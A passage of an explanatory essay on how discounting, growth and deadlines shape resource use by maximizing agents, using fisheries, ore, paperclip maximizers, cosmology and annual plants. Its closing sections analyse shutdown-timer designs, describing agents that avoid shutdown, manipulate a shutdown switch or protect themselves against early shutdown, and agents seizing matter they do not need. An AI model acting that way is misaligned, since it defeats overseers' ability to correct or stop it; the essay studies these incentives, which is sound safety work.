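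An agent may both discount future clips and invest in machines to make more of them. If its goal is linear, meaning that every clip adds the same amount, it should leave fish in the lake only if they grow at least as fast as the higher of its discount rate and the growth rate of the machines. If machines grow by 4% and the discount rate is 1%, the agent does better to build machines than to make clips at once, so the fish have to grow by at least 4%. If the discount rate is 6%, it does better to make clips at once, and the fish have to grow by at least 6%.

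The third premise of the argument for conservation is hard to satisfy, because a forest that grows by 3% a year must offer at least as good a return as any machine the agent knows how to build.

### When reinvestment stops paying

Machines can't keep growing at 5% a year forever. At that rate, a thousand tonnes of machines would grow to about 260 times the mass of the Earth in a thousand years. Long before then, the agent would run short of metal, energy or room, and g would fall. Once g falls below r, any living stock the agent still has is worth keeping again.

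An agent that foresees this can prepare for it by giving up very little. In the lake example, r is 5% and the machines grow by 6% a year for now. If the agent spares one tonne of fish out of 1,000, its machines take only about six days longer to reach any given size. The spared fish, left alone, grow back to 500 tonnes in about 138 years. A patient agent should therefore use up nearly all the fish but keep enough to restock the lake. If the species has a minimum viable stock, the agent needs to leave more than that.

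Reinvestment also stops being worthwhile when machines can't replace the resource. Suppose charcoal is the only fuel for the machines. As the wood runs out, an additional tonne becomes worth more machines, because they are useless without fuel. This increase in value is part of the return on a standing tree, so the agent should keep a tree if its growth rate plus the rate at which wood gains value is at least g. If trees grow by 3% a year and machines by 5%, the agent should keep a tree when wood gains at least 2% a year in value.

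If the agent can find another fuel, such as sunlight, wood stops gaining value and the trees lose this protection. So "no substitute" has to mean that the agent will not find one within its horizon, which is a harder condition to meet when the agent is good at inventing things.

*Intergenerational Equity with Individual Impatience in an OLG Model* (2013) finds that, in a model with both machines and a renewable resource, a planner who gives every generation equal weight follows a path of sustained growth, even if each person is impatient. The growth is in people's consumption, which a planner can in principle sustain while running down a particular forest.

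### Ore and other stocks that do not regrow

Iron ore left in the ground doesn't grow, so F′(x) is zero and no positive discount rate can satisfy F′(x) = δ. An agent with a linear goal and a positive discount rate digs up all the ore as soon as it can use it. An owner leaves ore in the ground only if it will be worth more later.

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out how fast the price of a resource such as oil must rise for its owners to keep it in the ground. *Hotelling's Theorem* explains the reasoning of an oil owner, who can either keep the oil or sell it and earn interest on the money. The owner should sell if the price is rising more slowly than the interest rate, and wait if it is rising faster. If all owners reason this way and extraction costs are ignored, the price ends up rising at the interest rate, which economists call Hotelling's rule. The rising price gives owners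 who care only about profit a strong incentive not to use up their oil too quickly.

A single agent with diminishing returns follows the same rule without a market. Suppose it has 1,000 tonnes of ore and, as in Manzoor's fishery, values each doubling of its yearly use equally. If its discount factor is 0.99, it should use 1% of the remaining ore every year, which is 10 tonnes in the first year, 9.9 in the second, and so on. As its yearly use falls, the value to it of an additional tonne rises by about 1% a year, which just offsets the discounting. After a century it still has about 366 tonnes. With a discount factor of 0.95, it starts by using 50 tonnes a year and has about 6 tonnes left after a century.

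In both cases the ore lasts forever, but only because the agent uses less and less of it. If the agent used a constant amount each year, the ore would run out, after 1,000 years at one tonne a year or after a million years at one kilogram a year. To keep its output constant, the agent has to replace ore with something else.

### The conditions of Solow and Hartwick

Solow (1973), in *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, asked how a society could treat all generations equally if it depended on a finite resource. He proved that consumption could stay constant forever under certain conditions, which Hamilton (1995) summarizes. Output has to follow a formula called the Cobb–Douglas production function:

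output = A × (machines)^a × (resource use per year)^b.

The constant A sets the scale of output. With exponents a and b, 1% more machines raises output by about a%, and 1% more ore raises it by about b%. No number of machines can produce output without ore, but enough machines can make up for any reduction in ore short of zero. Solow also requires a to be larger than b.

For example, suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, so that doubling the machines lets the agent produce the same output with a quarter of the ore. The agent starts with 100 machines and 1,000 tonnes of ore, adds one machine every year, and at first uses 10 tonnes of ore a year. After 100 years it has 200 machines and needs only 2.5 tonnes a year. After 1,000 years it has 1,100 machines and needs about 83 kilograms a year. If it continues forever, it uses exactly 1,000 tonnes in total.

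If a and b are both 0.2, doubling the machines only halves the need for ore. The amount of ore used each year then shrinks too slowly for the total to stay finite, so the agent runs out after about 172 years.

In 1977, the economist John Hartwick showed how much a society has to invest. His rule is to invest all the rents from the exhaustible resource in machines or other capital that people can produce. Rents are what the resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it. In the example, ore costs nothing to extract and earns a fifth of output, because b is 0.2. If output is worth five machines a year, the agent invests one machine's worth and can consume the other four every year forever.

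An agent that could do this would not necessarily choose to. Hamilton describes the ethical basis of Solow's work as Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, meaning that it judges welfare over time by that of the worst-off generation. An agent that maximizes discounted welfare has no such commitment to later years. In the example, an additional machine at first raises output by about 2% of its cost a year, so an agent with a discount rate of 3% would rather consume more now and let output fall later. Manzoor notes that maximizing discounted welfare can drive consumption toward zero even when a path with constant or rising consumption is available.

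Improving knowledge, like Solow's machines, can help maintain output as a resource runs down. In Manzoor's model, an owner whose discount rate exceeds the growth rate of a renewable resource runs the stock down toward zero, but output need not fall if technology improves fast enough. If the resource grows at 5%, the discount rate is 6%, and output rises by 0.5% for every 1% increase in the catch, knowledge has to raise output by at least 0.5% a year to keep it from falling. Manzoor calls a path sustainable if output does not fall, and strongly sustainable only if the stock also survives. Only the second would be sustainable in the sense of a lasting yield from the stock itself.

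Solow's conditions are much harder to meet when machines wear out. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) warn that a constant rate of decay in capital undermines the constant-consumption result. If 1% of the machines in the example break each year, the agent loses one of its 100 machines in the first year, and the one it adds only replaces it. The agent stays at 100 machines, keeps using 10 tonnes of ore a year, and runs out of ore after a century. It could invest more, but each extra machine increases the number it has to replace.

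The Cobb–Douglas formula implies that an agent with enough machines can get unlimited output from a tonne of ore. That can't be true of paperclips, even if the machines never wear out, because each clip needs a minimum amount of metal.

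## Agents that do not discount at all

An agent that does not discount (γ = 1) never passes up a larger harvest just because it comes late, so it seems the most likely to conserve resources. But for the same reason, it never needs to hurry and may put off making clips forever.

### The procrastination problem

Suppose a paperclip maximizer owns one machine, which it can either melt into a paperclip or use to build a second machine. If it keeps building, the number of machines doubles every year, so waiting n years and then melting everything gives 2^n clips. Ten years of waiting gives 1,024 clips, and eleven years gives 2,048. As people who discuss the paperclip maximizer online have pointed out, the agent always does better by building for another year, so it never makes a paperclip.

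More careful planning doesn't solve the agent's problem, because no plan is best. Whatever year n the agent picks for melting the machines, waiting until year n + 1 gives twice as many clips. The only other plan is never to melt them, which gives no clips and is worse than all the rest. Each decision to wait makes sense if the agent melts the machines later, but an agent that decides to wait every year never makes any clips.

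A paperclip maximizer that counts total production could melt half its machines into clips each year and let the other half double. Starting with one machine, it would make one clip a year forever. If it first let all its machines double each year for ten years, it would then make 1,024 clips a year forever. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them gives the agent no reason to prefer 1,024 clips a year to one.

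The problem can arise even when growth is slow and limited. Suppose the agent wants a single perfect paperclip, and each year of preparation halves its chance of failing. After n years the chance of success is 1 − 1/2^n, so another year always helps, though by year 30 it adds less than one in a billion. A strict maximizer would still keep preparing, while an agent that accepts a result very close to the best possible could stop and make the clip.

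Real machines eventually run out of metal, and once growth stops, waiting gains nothing. The undiscounted agent then has a best plan, but still no reason to hurry, because melting the machines a million years later gives the same total as melting them as soon as growth stops. If it sees any chance that a discovery will restart growth, and it loses nothing by waiting, it should keep waiting.

### Whether discounting is a cure

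One proposed cure is to give the agent a discount factor below 1. If its machines double every year, waiting n years is then worth

γ^n × 2^n = (2γ)^n.

This still grows with n whenever γ is above 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.6 is very impatient by human standards, valuing a clip ten years away at less than a hundredth of a clip today, but it never makes a clip.

An agent with discount factor γ gains by waiting another year if output grows by a factor of more than 1/γ in that year. The agent therefore has a best date to stop waiting only if the yearly growth factor eventually falls below 1/γ and stays there. For γ = 0.99, growth has to fall below about 1.01% a year.

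An agent that spreads through space at a constant speed controls a volume that grows as the cube of time, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. If it can make n³ clips after n years, its output grows by 33% between years 10 and 11, but by only about 3% between years 100 and 101. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best time to convert everything into clips is year 298, roughly when annual growth drops below 1.01%.

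| Clips available after n years | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | no best date | no best date | no best date |
| 1.005^n | convert at once | no best date | no best date |
| n³ | year 298 | about year 3,000 | no best date |

Whether discounting works therefore depends on facts about growth that a designer may not know. Discounting also changes what the agent wants. If a designer wants as many clips as possible and adds a discount factor only to make the agent stop building, the agent will convert in year 298 even when it could make eight times as many clips by waiting another 298 years. An agent with γ = 1 has no reason to adopt a lower value, because under its current goal the change would lose clips.

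### The doubling box and the philanthropist's paradox

In the doubling box thought experiment, a sealed box holds one unit of whatever its immortal owner values. The contents double every day until the owner opens the box, and the owner gets nothing before then. No day is the best one to open it, because waiting one more day would always yield twice as much.

One reply is that a real agent has limited memory, so it can store only finitely many possible rules for when to open the box. Among the rules that eventually open it, one waits the longest, and that rule is the agent's best. But even a short rule can produce an extremely long wait, such as "open the box when this slow computer program finishes." The agent would eventually get its reward, but probably long after any physical box had decayed.

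The philanthropist's paradox applies the same reasoning to charity. A donor who values happiness equally whenever it occurs can give money away now or invest it. If the fund doubles every 50 years, it can do 16 times as much good after 200 years, and more after that, so the donor never gives. Unlike a production maximizer, however, the donor can reach a point where further growth is useless, because the fund can already pay to solve every problem it could address. This doesn't happen if the cost of solving those problems grows at least as fast as the fund.

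Caring only about people who are alive now seems to solve the paradox, because they will not live to benefit from a very late gift. Suppose 1% of today's population dies each year, births keep the population constant, and a gift helps everyone alive equally. After 50 years the fund has doubled but half the original people are dead, so giving then does them as much good as giving immediately. The best date is about year 28, when the fund has grown by 47% and 72% of the original people are alive. Giving then does them 6% more good than giving immediately.

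But in year 28, the donor cares about everyone alive then, including the people born since the start. The calculation gives the same result, so the donor waits another 28 years, and then another 28. In the end, the money helps no one who was alive at the start, as the donor could have foreseen.

### Comparing plans that never end

Economists have long tried to plan for an endless future without discounting. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much a nation should save if it gives every generation equal weight. Cai and Nitta, in *Treating the Future Equally*, quote his view that discounting "is ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination." Ramsey avoided infinite totals by measuring how far each year's utility fell short of the highest attainable level, which he called bliss. If a plan approaches bliss quickly enough, its total shortfall is finite,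 and the best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall.

The lake from the fishery example illustrates this and later methods. It holds 1,000 tonnes of fish when full, and its maximum sustainable yield is 12.5 tonnes a year, reached when the stock is 500 tonnes. The table compares five plans that start with a full lake, counting only the fish that the owner uses.

| Plan | Tonnes used after T years, for large T | Long-run average per year |
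|---|---|---|
| Use 500 tonnes, then 12.5 a year | 500 + 12.5T | 12.5 |
| Catch 500 tonnes and throw them away, then use 12.5 a year | 12.5T | 12.5 |
| Use 999 tonnes, close the lake for 138 years, then use 12.5 a year | 12.5T − 728 | 12.5 |
| Use 600 tonnes, then 12 a year | 600 + 12T | 12 |
| Use all 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 | 0 |

Ramsey's method needs a benchmark, and the natural one here is 12.5 tonnes a year. The owner who uses 500 tonnes and then 12.5 a year finishes 500 tonnes above the benchmark, which is the best result of the five. The owner who keeps only 400 tonnes of fish falls half a tonne short every year after the first catch, so the total shortfall grows without limit.

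The overtaking criterion compares plans without a benchmark. One plan overtakes another if its running total stays ahead from some year onward. Keeping 500 tonnes in the lake takes 40 years to overtake emptying it and 200 years to overtake keeping 400 tonnes. No other plan for this lake overtakes keeping 500 tonnes.

This criterion can't rank every pair of plans. Suppose one boat lands one tonne in year 1 and two tonnes in every later odd year, while another lands two tonnes in every even year. The lead in total catch changes every year, so neither boat permanently overtakes the other.

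Cai and Nitta prove that, under two conditions, an undiscounted planner can find an optimal path by solving the problem for T years and then letting T grow. For the lake, the best T-year plan keeps 500 tonnes until the last moment and then catches them all. As T grows, the final catch comes later, and in the limit the plan keeps 500 tonnes forever.

The same method fails badly for the maximizer with doubling machines. Its best T-year plan is to build until year T and then melt everything, so as T grows, the plan approaches building forever without ever melting anything. Cai and Nitta's model excludes this case by limiting growth. Above a certain size, the capital stock shrinks even if the owner reinvests everything.

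The long-run average is the limit, as T increases, of the total catch after T years divided by T. For the lake, the highest possible average is the maximum sustainable yield, which is rK/4 in the logistic model. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, show that a family of patient preferences, including the long-run average, leads to this yield from any starting stock above zero. They also consider a fishery where the owner miscounts the fish or misses the intended catch. There, no policy that lets the fish die out in finite time is optimal if some policy can avoid extinction and give a positive average catch.

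But an agent that is patient in this sense is indifferent to waste. Khan and Stinchcombe call an agent's preferences patient if the agent is indifferent between any two streams of results that differ in only finitely many periods. The first three plans in the table tie at 12.5 tonnes a year, although one owner throws away 500 tonnes of fish and another nearly wipes out the stock. An owner could close the lake for a million years, or destroy and rebuild the boats a thousand times, and still score 12.5. The owner can use this criterion to choose where the stock should end up, but it gives no reason to get there soon or efficiently.

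The mathematician David Blackwell proposed a stricter test in 1962. A plan is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is best at every discount factor between that threshold and 1. The wasteful plan, which throws away 500 tonnes today, fails this test because a loss today counts in full at any discount factor.

If the owner can keep only a multiple of 100 tonnes, keeping 500 is best for every discount rate below 0.5%, and is therefore Blackwell optimal. If the owner can keep any amount, no plan is Blackwell optimal, because the best stock keeps changing as the rate falls. It is 490 tonnes at a discount rate of 0.1% and 499 at 0.01%, and it reaches 500 only when the rate is zero. Keeping 500 tonnes still beats keeping any other fixed amount once the rate is low enough, but how low it must be depends on the other amount.

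These criteria work for the lake because it has a maximum sustainable yield, but they don't solve the procrastination problem. A maximizer whose machines double without limit can always reach a higher yearly output by building for another year, so it does better by delaying longer whether it is judged by its running total, its average or its discounted value at any γ near 1.

### Vauban's forests

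In the late 1600s, the French military engineer Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban made a plan for forests that did not discount future costs or benefits. According to Khan and Stinchcombe, he observed that people were overexploiting forests all over France. A replanted forest began to produce after slightly less than 100 years and became fully productive only after 200. Vauban added up the small early costs and large late benefits, assuming that French society would last at least 200 years. He concluded that only the government and the church could, and should, undertake such projects.

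Discounting explains why he ruled out private owners. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, a planter would need wood worth 169 times the planting cost to break even if all of it were harvested after 100 years, and about 28,500 times the cost if it were harvested after 200.

An agent that doesn't discount would rather plant a forest than leave the land bare, but, as with the maximizer's forest and machines, it wouldn't plant if another investment paid better. Vauban's plan is a good example of patience leading to conservation, but it depends on the government either wanting timber it may not be able to buy later or having no equally good investment.

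### What delay costs in an expanding universe

A maximizer that does not discount waits because it seems to lose nothing by waiting. In the physical universe, however, waiting leaves it with fewer resources, because stars burn their fuel and galaxies move out of reach.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that humanity wastes energy that could have supported worthwhile lives every year before it colonizes space. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, he estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

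Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than haste, even though delay wastes resources. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of what they could provide, while a catastrophe could lose everything. If the resources would last a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose 1% of them. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

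Wasted starlight may matter even less to an agent with better technology. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, so an agent that could use this process would lose very little by letting stars shine for a while.

The loss of whole galaxies matters more. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today can never reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Astronomers call this boundary the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

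Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies remain within reach and that about three become unreachable each year. By volume, he puts the loss at one part in five billion a year. In *The precipice* (2020), he argues that this relative loss is what matters, and that it is too slow to justify rushing.

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost, by Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
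| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in the Local Group |

For an agent whose score is proportional to the number of galaxies it reaches, the loss of reachable galaxies at first works like a discount rate of one part in five billion a year, which is 50 million times lower than a rate of 1%. A year spent improving its spacecraft is worthwhile if it raises its expected score by more than one part in five billion, so the agent could reasonably prepare for millions of years, but not forever.

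The expansion also limits how much the agent can gain by spreading. Ord calculates that an agent travelling at the speed of light could reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion. By then, cubic growth would have ended. All this assumes the standard model of cosmology. If the expansion eventually stops accelerating, the reachable universe may have no such limit, and the procrastination problem could return.

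### Waiting for a colder universe

An agent can set out early to gather resources and still use them late. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilizations might gather matter quickly and then wait more than a trillion years to use it. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and suggest it as a reason we see no aliens.

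The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. That minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can do many calculations without erasing bits, but they still have to erase bits when they correct errors. If the temperature falls by half, the same energy can erase twice as many bits.

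Radiation left over from the early universe now keeps empty space at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It cools as space expands, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the temperature will stop falling at about 10^−30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years. A given amount of energy could then support about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it can today. By this estimate, the Earth's mass could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

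Because the universe will cool only to a minimum temperature, the agent has a date to stop waiting. If the universe kept cooling forever, energy would always be worth more later and the agent would always have a reason to wait, which Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge." This is the same procrastination problem as before, with energy in place of machines. They also suggest an earlier date to start using the energy, about 270 billion years from now, when quantum effects rather than heat begin to limit error correction.

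Only an extremely patient agent would wait for either date. Ord says that distances in the far future will double every 12 billion years, so the temperature will halve and a given amount of energy will allow twice as much computation. The computing value of energy will therefore grow by about one part in 17 billion a year, and an agent that discounts faster than this should use its energy now. With γ = 0.99, even a gain of 10^30 justifies waiting at most about 6,900 years.

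Sandberg and colleagues reply that an advanced civilization might discount according to the time it experiences rather than the time that actually passes. If it could hibernate safely, a trillion years would seem to pass in an instant. It would still have to ensure that its members kept to the plan and defend its territory against rivals while it hibernated.

Computing quickly in the later era would also be wasteful, because computers that run fast heat themselves up. In one of the paper's examples, a civilization with the mass of a supercluster runs for 5.7 × 10^44 years on about as much power as a large modern power plant produces. If the civilization has a deadline and its own heat sets its temperature, the number of bit erasures it can perform grows only as the fourth root of the time available, so it needs sixteen times as long to do twice as much computation.

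Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that computers don't have to release their waste heat into empty space. The resource an agent uses up is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder. An agent can use one bit of negentropy to erase one bit of information at any time, whatever the temperature of space.

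An agent can run an engine on the temperature difference between a hot object and a cold one, use the engine to erase bits, and put the waste heat into the cold object. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. If the agent does this carefully, it uses up only the temperature difference, which would not have been any larger if the agent had waited for the universe to cool. The present universe is full of such differences, so the agent can start computing now without giving up a larger reward later.

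Waiting does help after the agent has used up all the differences within its own matter. Bennett and colleagues consider a store of matter at temperature T_R surrounded by space at temperature T. Letting the matter cool to T can erase a number of bits proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

If the matter is at 300 kelvin and space cools from 3 kelvin to 0.003, a patient agent that waits for the lowest temperature erases about 1,060 times as many bits as a greedy one that starts at 3 kelvin and continues as space cools. The greedy agent gains almost nothing after its first round because it never lets a useful temperature difference build up again.

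Even then, the agent could build an insulated container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use that as its cold object. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only after the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted it. They add that a more realistic model of the far future might remove even this reason to wait.

The objection seems to defeat the case for sleeping now, but not the claim that cold will eventually be valuable. It also applies beyond computing, to any goal that involves arranging matter and losing some energy to friction, such as making paperclips. It gives the agent a reason to take control of matter sooner, including inert matter that would otherwise be worthless to it, because matter outside its control goes on wasting negentropy. A maximizer that does not discount would therefore have little reason to leave distant stars alone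 while it waited.

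## What a known deadline does

An undiscounted agent whose machines double every year has no best plan, because building for one more year always gives twice as many clips. With a deadline, it does have one. If only the clips that exist at the end of year 100 count, the agent should build machines until the last day and then melt them all into clips. Discounting doesn't guarantee a best plan, because the number of machines may grow faster than the discount rate.

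An agent with a deadline at the end of year 100 can be perfectly patient in year 50 and still not care whether any of the resource is left in year 101.

### Keeping a stock until the last day

The lake from the earlier examples grows fastest at half capacity, K/2, when 500 tonnes of fish add 12.5 tonnes a year. Suppose it starts full, with 1,000 tonnes, and the owner doesn't discount, can catch any amount in a day at no cost, and counts only the fish caught by the end of year 100. The total catch is then

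fish at the start + growth over the century − fish left at the end.

The owner can't change the number of fish at the start, so the best plan is to get as much growth from them as possible and leave none at the end. The owner catches 500 tonnes on the first day, then the 12.5 tonnes of growth each year for a century, and the other 500 tonnes on the last day. The total catch is 2,250 tonnes, compared with 1,750 if the owner leaves the last 500 in the lake and 1,000 if the owner empties the lake at the start.

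| Owner | Stock during the century | Stock after year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, no deadline | 500 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| No discounting, deadline at the end of year 100 | 500 tonnes | none |
| 4% discount rate, no deadline | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 4% discount rate, deadline at the end of year 100 | 100 tonnes | none |

An inspector who visited in year 60 couldn't distinguish between the two owners who don't discount the future. The impatient owner without a deadline would look worse than either of them, but would leave more fish in year 101 than the patient owner with a deadline.

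Moving the deadline closer doesn't change how many fish the owner leaves in the water until then. Even with only a year left, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 12.5 tonnes before the deadline, so the owner still waits until the last day to catch them.

If the boats can catch only 50 tonnes a year, the owner has to start emptying the lake about 12 years before the deadline. Harvest costs can save some of the fish. In the earlier example, the last 100 tonnes cost more to catch than they are worth, so the owner leaves them, and the lake could regrow to 500 tonnes in about 44 years.

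Ore doesn't regrow, so a deadline affects only how the owner spreads its use over time. If the agent with 1,000 tonnes of ore from the earlier example doesn't discount and has a deadline in 100 years, it uses 10 tonnes a year and finishes with none. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no deadline, it still had about 366 tonnes after a century.

### Building first and producing last

An agent with a deadline and a way to build machines must also choose between building more machines and making what it wants. Suppose each machine can either copy itself, so that the number of machines grows at a rate *g*, or make *a* clips per year. Metal is plentiful, clips don't wear out, and the agent wants as many clips as possible to exist at date *T*.

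With τ years left, a machine that makes clips until the end will make aτ of them. A year's work can therefore produce either a clips or g new machines, each of which will go on to make about aτ clips. (The comparison is exact for very short periods of work.) Copying is better when

g × aτ > a, or τ > 1/g.

The agent should build only machines until 1/g years before the deadline, and then make only clips. With g = 10%, it starts making clips ten years before the deadline. The number of clips a machine makes per year cancels out of the calculation, so using machines that make clips faster doesn't change the date of the switch.

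The table shows what happens if the agent starts with one machine and has 100 years, with a = 50 and growth that compounds continuously.

| Years spent making clips at the end | Machines at the switch | Clips at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 2,981 | 2.98 million |
| 10 | 8,103 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | 13,360 | 3.34 million |
| 0 | 22,026 | none |

In the bottom row, the agent ends up with a huge number of useless machines. It could avoid this waste by melting them. If each machine melts into s clips, its salvage value, then a machine with τ years left is worth aτ + s clips, and copying is better when

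g(aτ + s) > a, or τ > 1/g − s/a.

The term s/a is the time a machine needs to make as many clips as its own metal would yield. With s = 200 and a = 50, that is four years, so the final phase shrinks from ten years to six. The agent has 12,088 machines when it switches. Each makes 300 clips over those six years and yields 200 more when melted down, for a total of about 6.04 million.

If s, the number of paperclips a machine melts into, is 500 or more, the agent never uses its machines to make clips. It spends the hundred years building more machines and melts them all on the last day, which gives about 11 million clips when s is exactly 500.

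An agent with less time left than 1/g − s/a never builds a machine. With g = 10% and s = 200, an agent with five years left immediately uses its one machine to make clips.

### Plants and wasps

Biologists found the same plan while studying organisms that live for a single season. An annual plant can use the products of photosynthesis to grow more leaves, stems and roots, or to make seeds. The leaves correspond to machines, with the end of the season as the deadline. In *Basic Optimal Control Problems*, Lenhart and Workman use this as an introductory example of how to find the best way to control a system over time.

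Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, calculated the schedule that gives the most seed. A plant with a growing season of length t_s should put everything into growth until

t_s + r/R − 1/(RL),

and then put everything into seeds. R is how much new material a unit of leaf produces per day, L is the fraction of the plant's body that is leaf, and r is the fraction of leaf weight that the plant can reuse for seeds when the season ends.

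Each unit of plant body produces RL units of new material a day, so RL is the plant's growth rate and 1/(RL) matches 1/g in the machine model. Reusing leaves is like melting machines, so r/R matches s/a. Suppose a gram of leaf produces 0.1 grams a day and half the plant is leaf, so the plant grows by 5% a day. If it can't reuse its leaves, it should switch to making seeds 20 days before the season ends. If it can reuse half the weight of its leaves, it should switch 15 days before the end.

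Many wasp and bumblebee colonies also last one season. They raise workers, which help the colony grow, and new queens and males, which carry its genes into the next year. *Workers, sexuals, or both?* (Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke, 2009) describes how Macevicz and Oster predicted in 1976 that natural selection should favor a phase of exponential growth in such colonies, followed by a phase in which the colony puts all its resources into reproduction. The switch should happen roughly one generation before the season ends.

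Two species of wasp, *Polistes fuscatus* and *Vespa orientalis*, switch suddenly from raising workers to raising queens, according to the thesis *Optimal time--energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*. The thesis also finds that a sudden switch is best if twice the resources produce twice as many queens. If returns diminish, raising both at once can be better. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) traces the sharp switch in plant models to the assumption that growth and reproduction are independent.

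Biologists have seen several social insects produce both kinds of offspring at once, and they often explain this as a hedge against variable seasons. Cohen's plants also switch gradually when the length of the season is random. So the evidence supports the order, growth first and reproduction later, better than it supports a sudden switch. A paperclip maximizer might also overlap the two phases if, for example, it had room for only a few clip-making machines at a time.

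### The turnpike theorem

In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow compared long-term economic plans to car journeys. A driver should take local roads for a short trip, but for a long one should usually get on the turnpike, a fast toll road, even if it is out of the way at both ends. Similarly, an economy with enough time should move to the mix of capital that grows fastest and stay close to it for most of the period, whatever mix it starts with or needs at the end. Economists later proved several versions of this result, known as the turnpike theorem.

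A small example uses two kinds of machine, miners and smelters. Building either kind takes both ore and metal, so the scarcer kind limits growth. Each year, one new machine is built for every five machines of the scarcer kind. If the machines are split evenly between the two kinds, the total grows by 10% a year. If three quarters are of one kind, it grows by only 5%.

Suppose an agent starts with 900 miners and 100 smelters. It should build only smelters for about 11 years, until it has 900 of each, and then build equal numbers. If its goal is to have as many smelters as possible at the deadline, it should stop building miners five years before the end, because a new miner would then help build less than one smelter in the time left. An agent that wants as many miners as possible would follow the same plan until those last five years, and then build only miners.

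The lake's turnpike is a stock of 500 tonnes. If the owner must leave 900 tonnes after 200 years, the best plan is to catch 500 tonnes at once, take 12.5 tonnes a year for 156 years, and stop fishing for the last 44. If the owner has only 30 years, the stock doesn't have time to fall to 500 tonnes and recover to 900. The best plan is then to catch about 332 tonnes on the first day and nothing after that.

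Agents with long deadlines therefore behave alike early on even if their goals differ, because growth serves all of their goals. Their behavior diverges late, when each has to use its general-purpose machines to make what it wants. The next table compares three agents that each start with one machine and have 100 years. As before, g is 10% and each machine can make 50 items a year. A machine can be melted into 200 clips but can't be turned into stamps.

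| What the goal counts | Builds only machines until | Makes the product until | Melts the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips existing at the end of year 100 | year 94 | the last day | on the last day |
| Stamps existing at the end of year 100 | year 90 | the last day | never |
| Clip-time up to the end of year 100 | about year 81 | year 96 | in year 96 |

The clip-time maximizer starts making clips sooner because an early clip exists for longer. It melts its machines into clips four years before the end because clips made on the last day would add almost nothing to its score.

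For the first 80 years, nobody could identify these agents' goals from what they built. Bostrom's thesis about convergent instrumental values is most accurate in this period. But the agents behave alike only while growth remains the best investment, and only if their goals give little weight to early results. An agent that wants a paperclip this afternoon would invest little or nothing in growth.

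### A deadline as a shutdown timer

The AI researcher David Dalrymple has proposed using deadlines to make AI systems shut themselves down. Theoretical work often assumes that an agent gets the same reward for the same situation at any time and that it could run forever. An agent like that usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't earn more reward once it is off. But an agent with a clock can have one reward function before noon and a different one afterwards. It can still plan consistently, because it knows in advance when the reward function will change.

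Dalrymple's shutdown timer combines two reward functions. Until the time limit, the agent receives rewards for its task. After the limit, it receives a penalty unless it has shut down. The penalty is the most the agent could gain from the task, multiplied by a constant C greater than 1.

Suppose a laundry robot earns between 0 and 1 points a minute for ten minutes, for a maximum of 10 points. If C is 1,000, the robot loses 10,000 points if it fails to shut down. A 1% chance of failing is then an expected loss of 100 points, more than the robot can earn from the task. As long as some plan is certain to end in shutdown, the best plan has at most a 1-in-C chance of failing, which here is 0.1%.

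Researchers had earlier tried to design an agent with a shutdown switch that people could press at any time, but the agent might try to stop them from pressing it or make them press it. With a timer, the date arrives whatever the agent does, so it has no human decision to manipulate. The agent also shouldn't want to tamper with its own clock, because it judges tampering by its present reward function, and a wrong clock would lead it to keep running past the deadline and incur the penalty.

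The timer doesn't let anyone correct the agent before the time runs out, and the agent may resist an early shutdown. Suppose the laundry robot could spend two of its ten minutes protecting itself from interference. This would be worthwhile if it otherwise had more than about a 20% chance of losing all its reward to an early shutdown. The robot has no reason to start a plan that would take a day to produce a benefit. But a task that takes years needs a deadline years away, and a longer deadline makes more long-term plans worthwhile.

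The timer also gives the agent no reason to conserve what it uses. If a machine with a shutdown timer owned the lake, it would catch the last 500 tonnes of fish and then switch itself off on time.

### Training agents to look only a few steps ahead

Designers can also limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and learns to choose actions that lead to more reward. Ordinary training credits an early action for rewards that come much later, so the agent can learn to invest.

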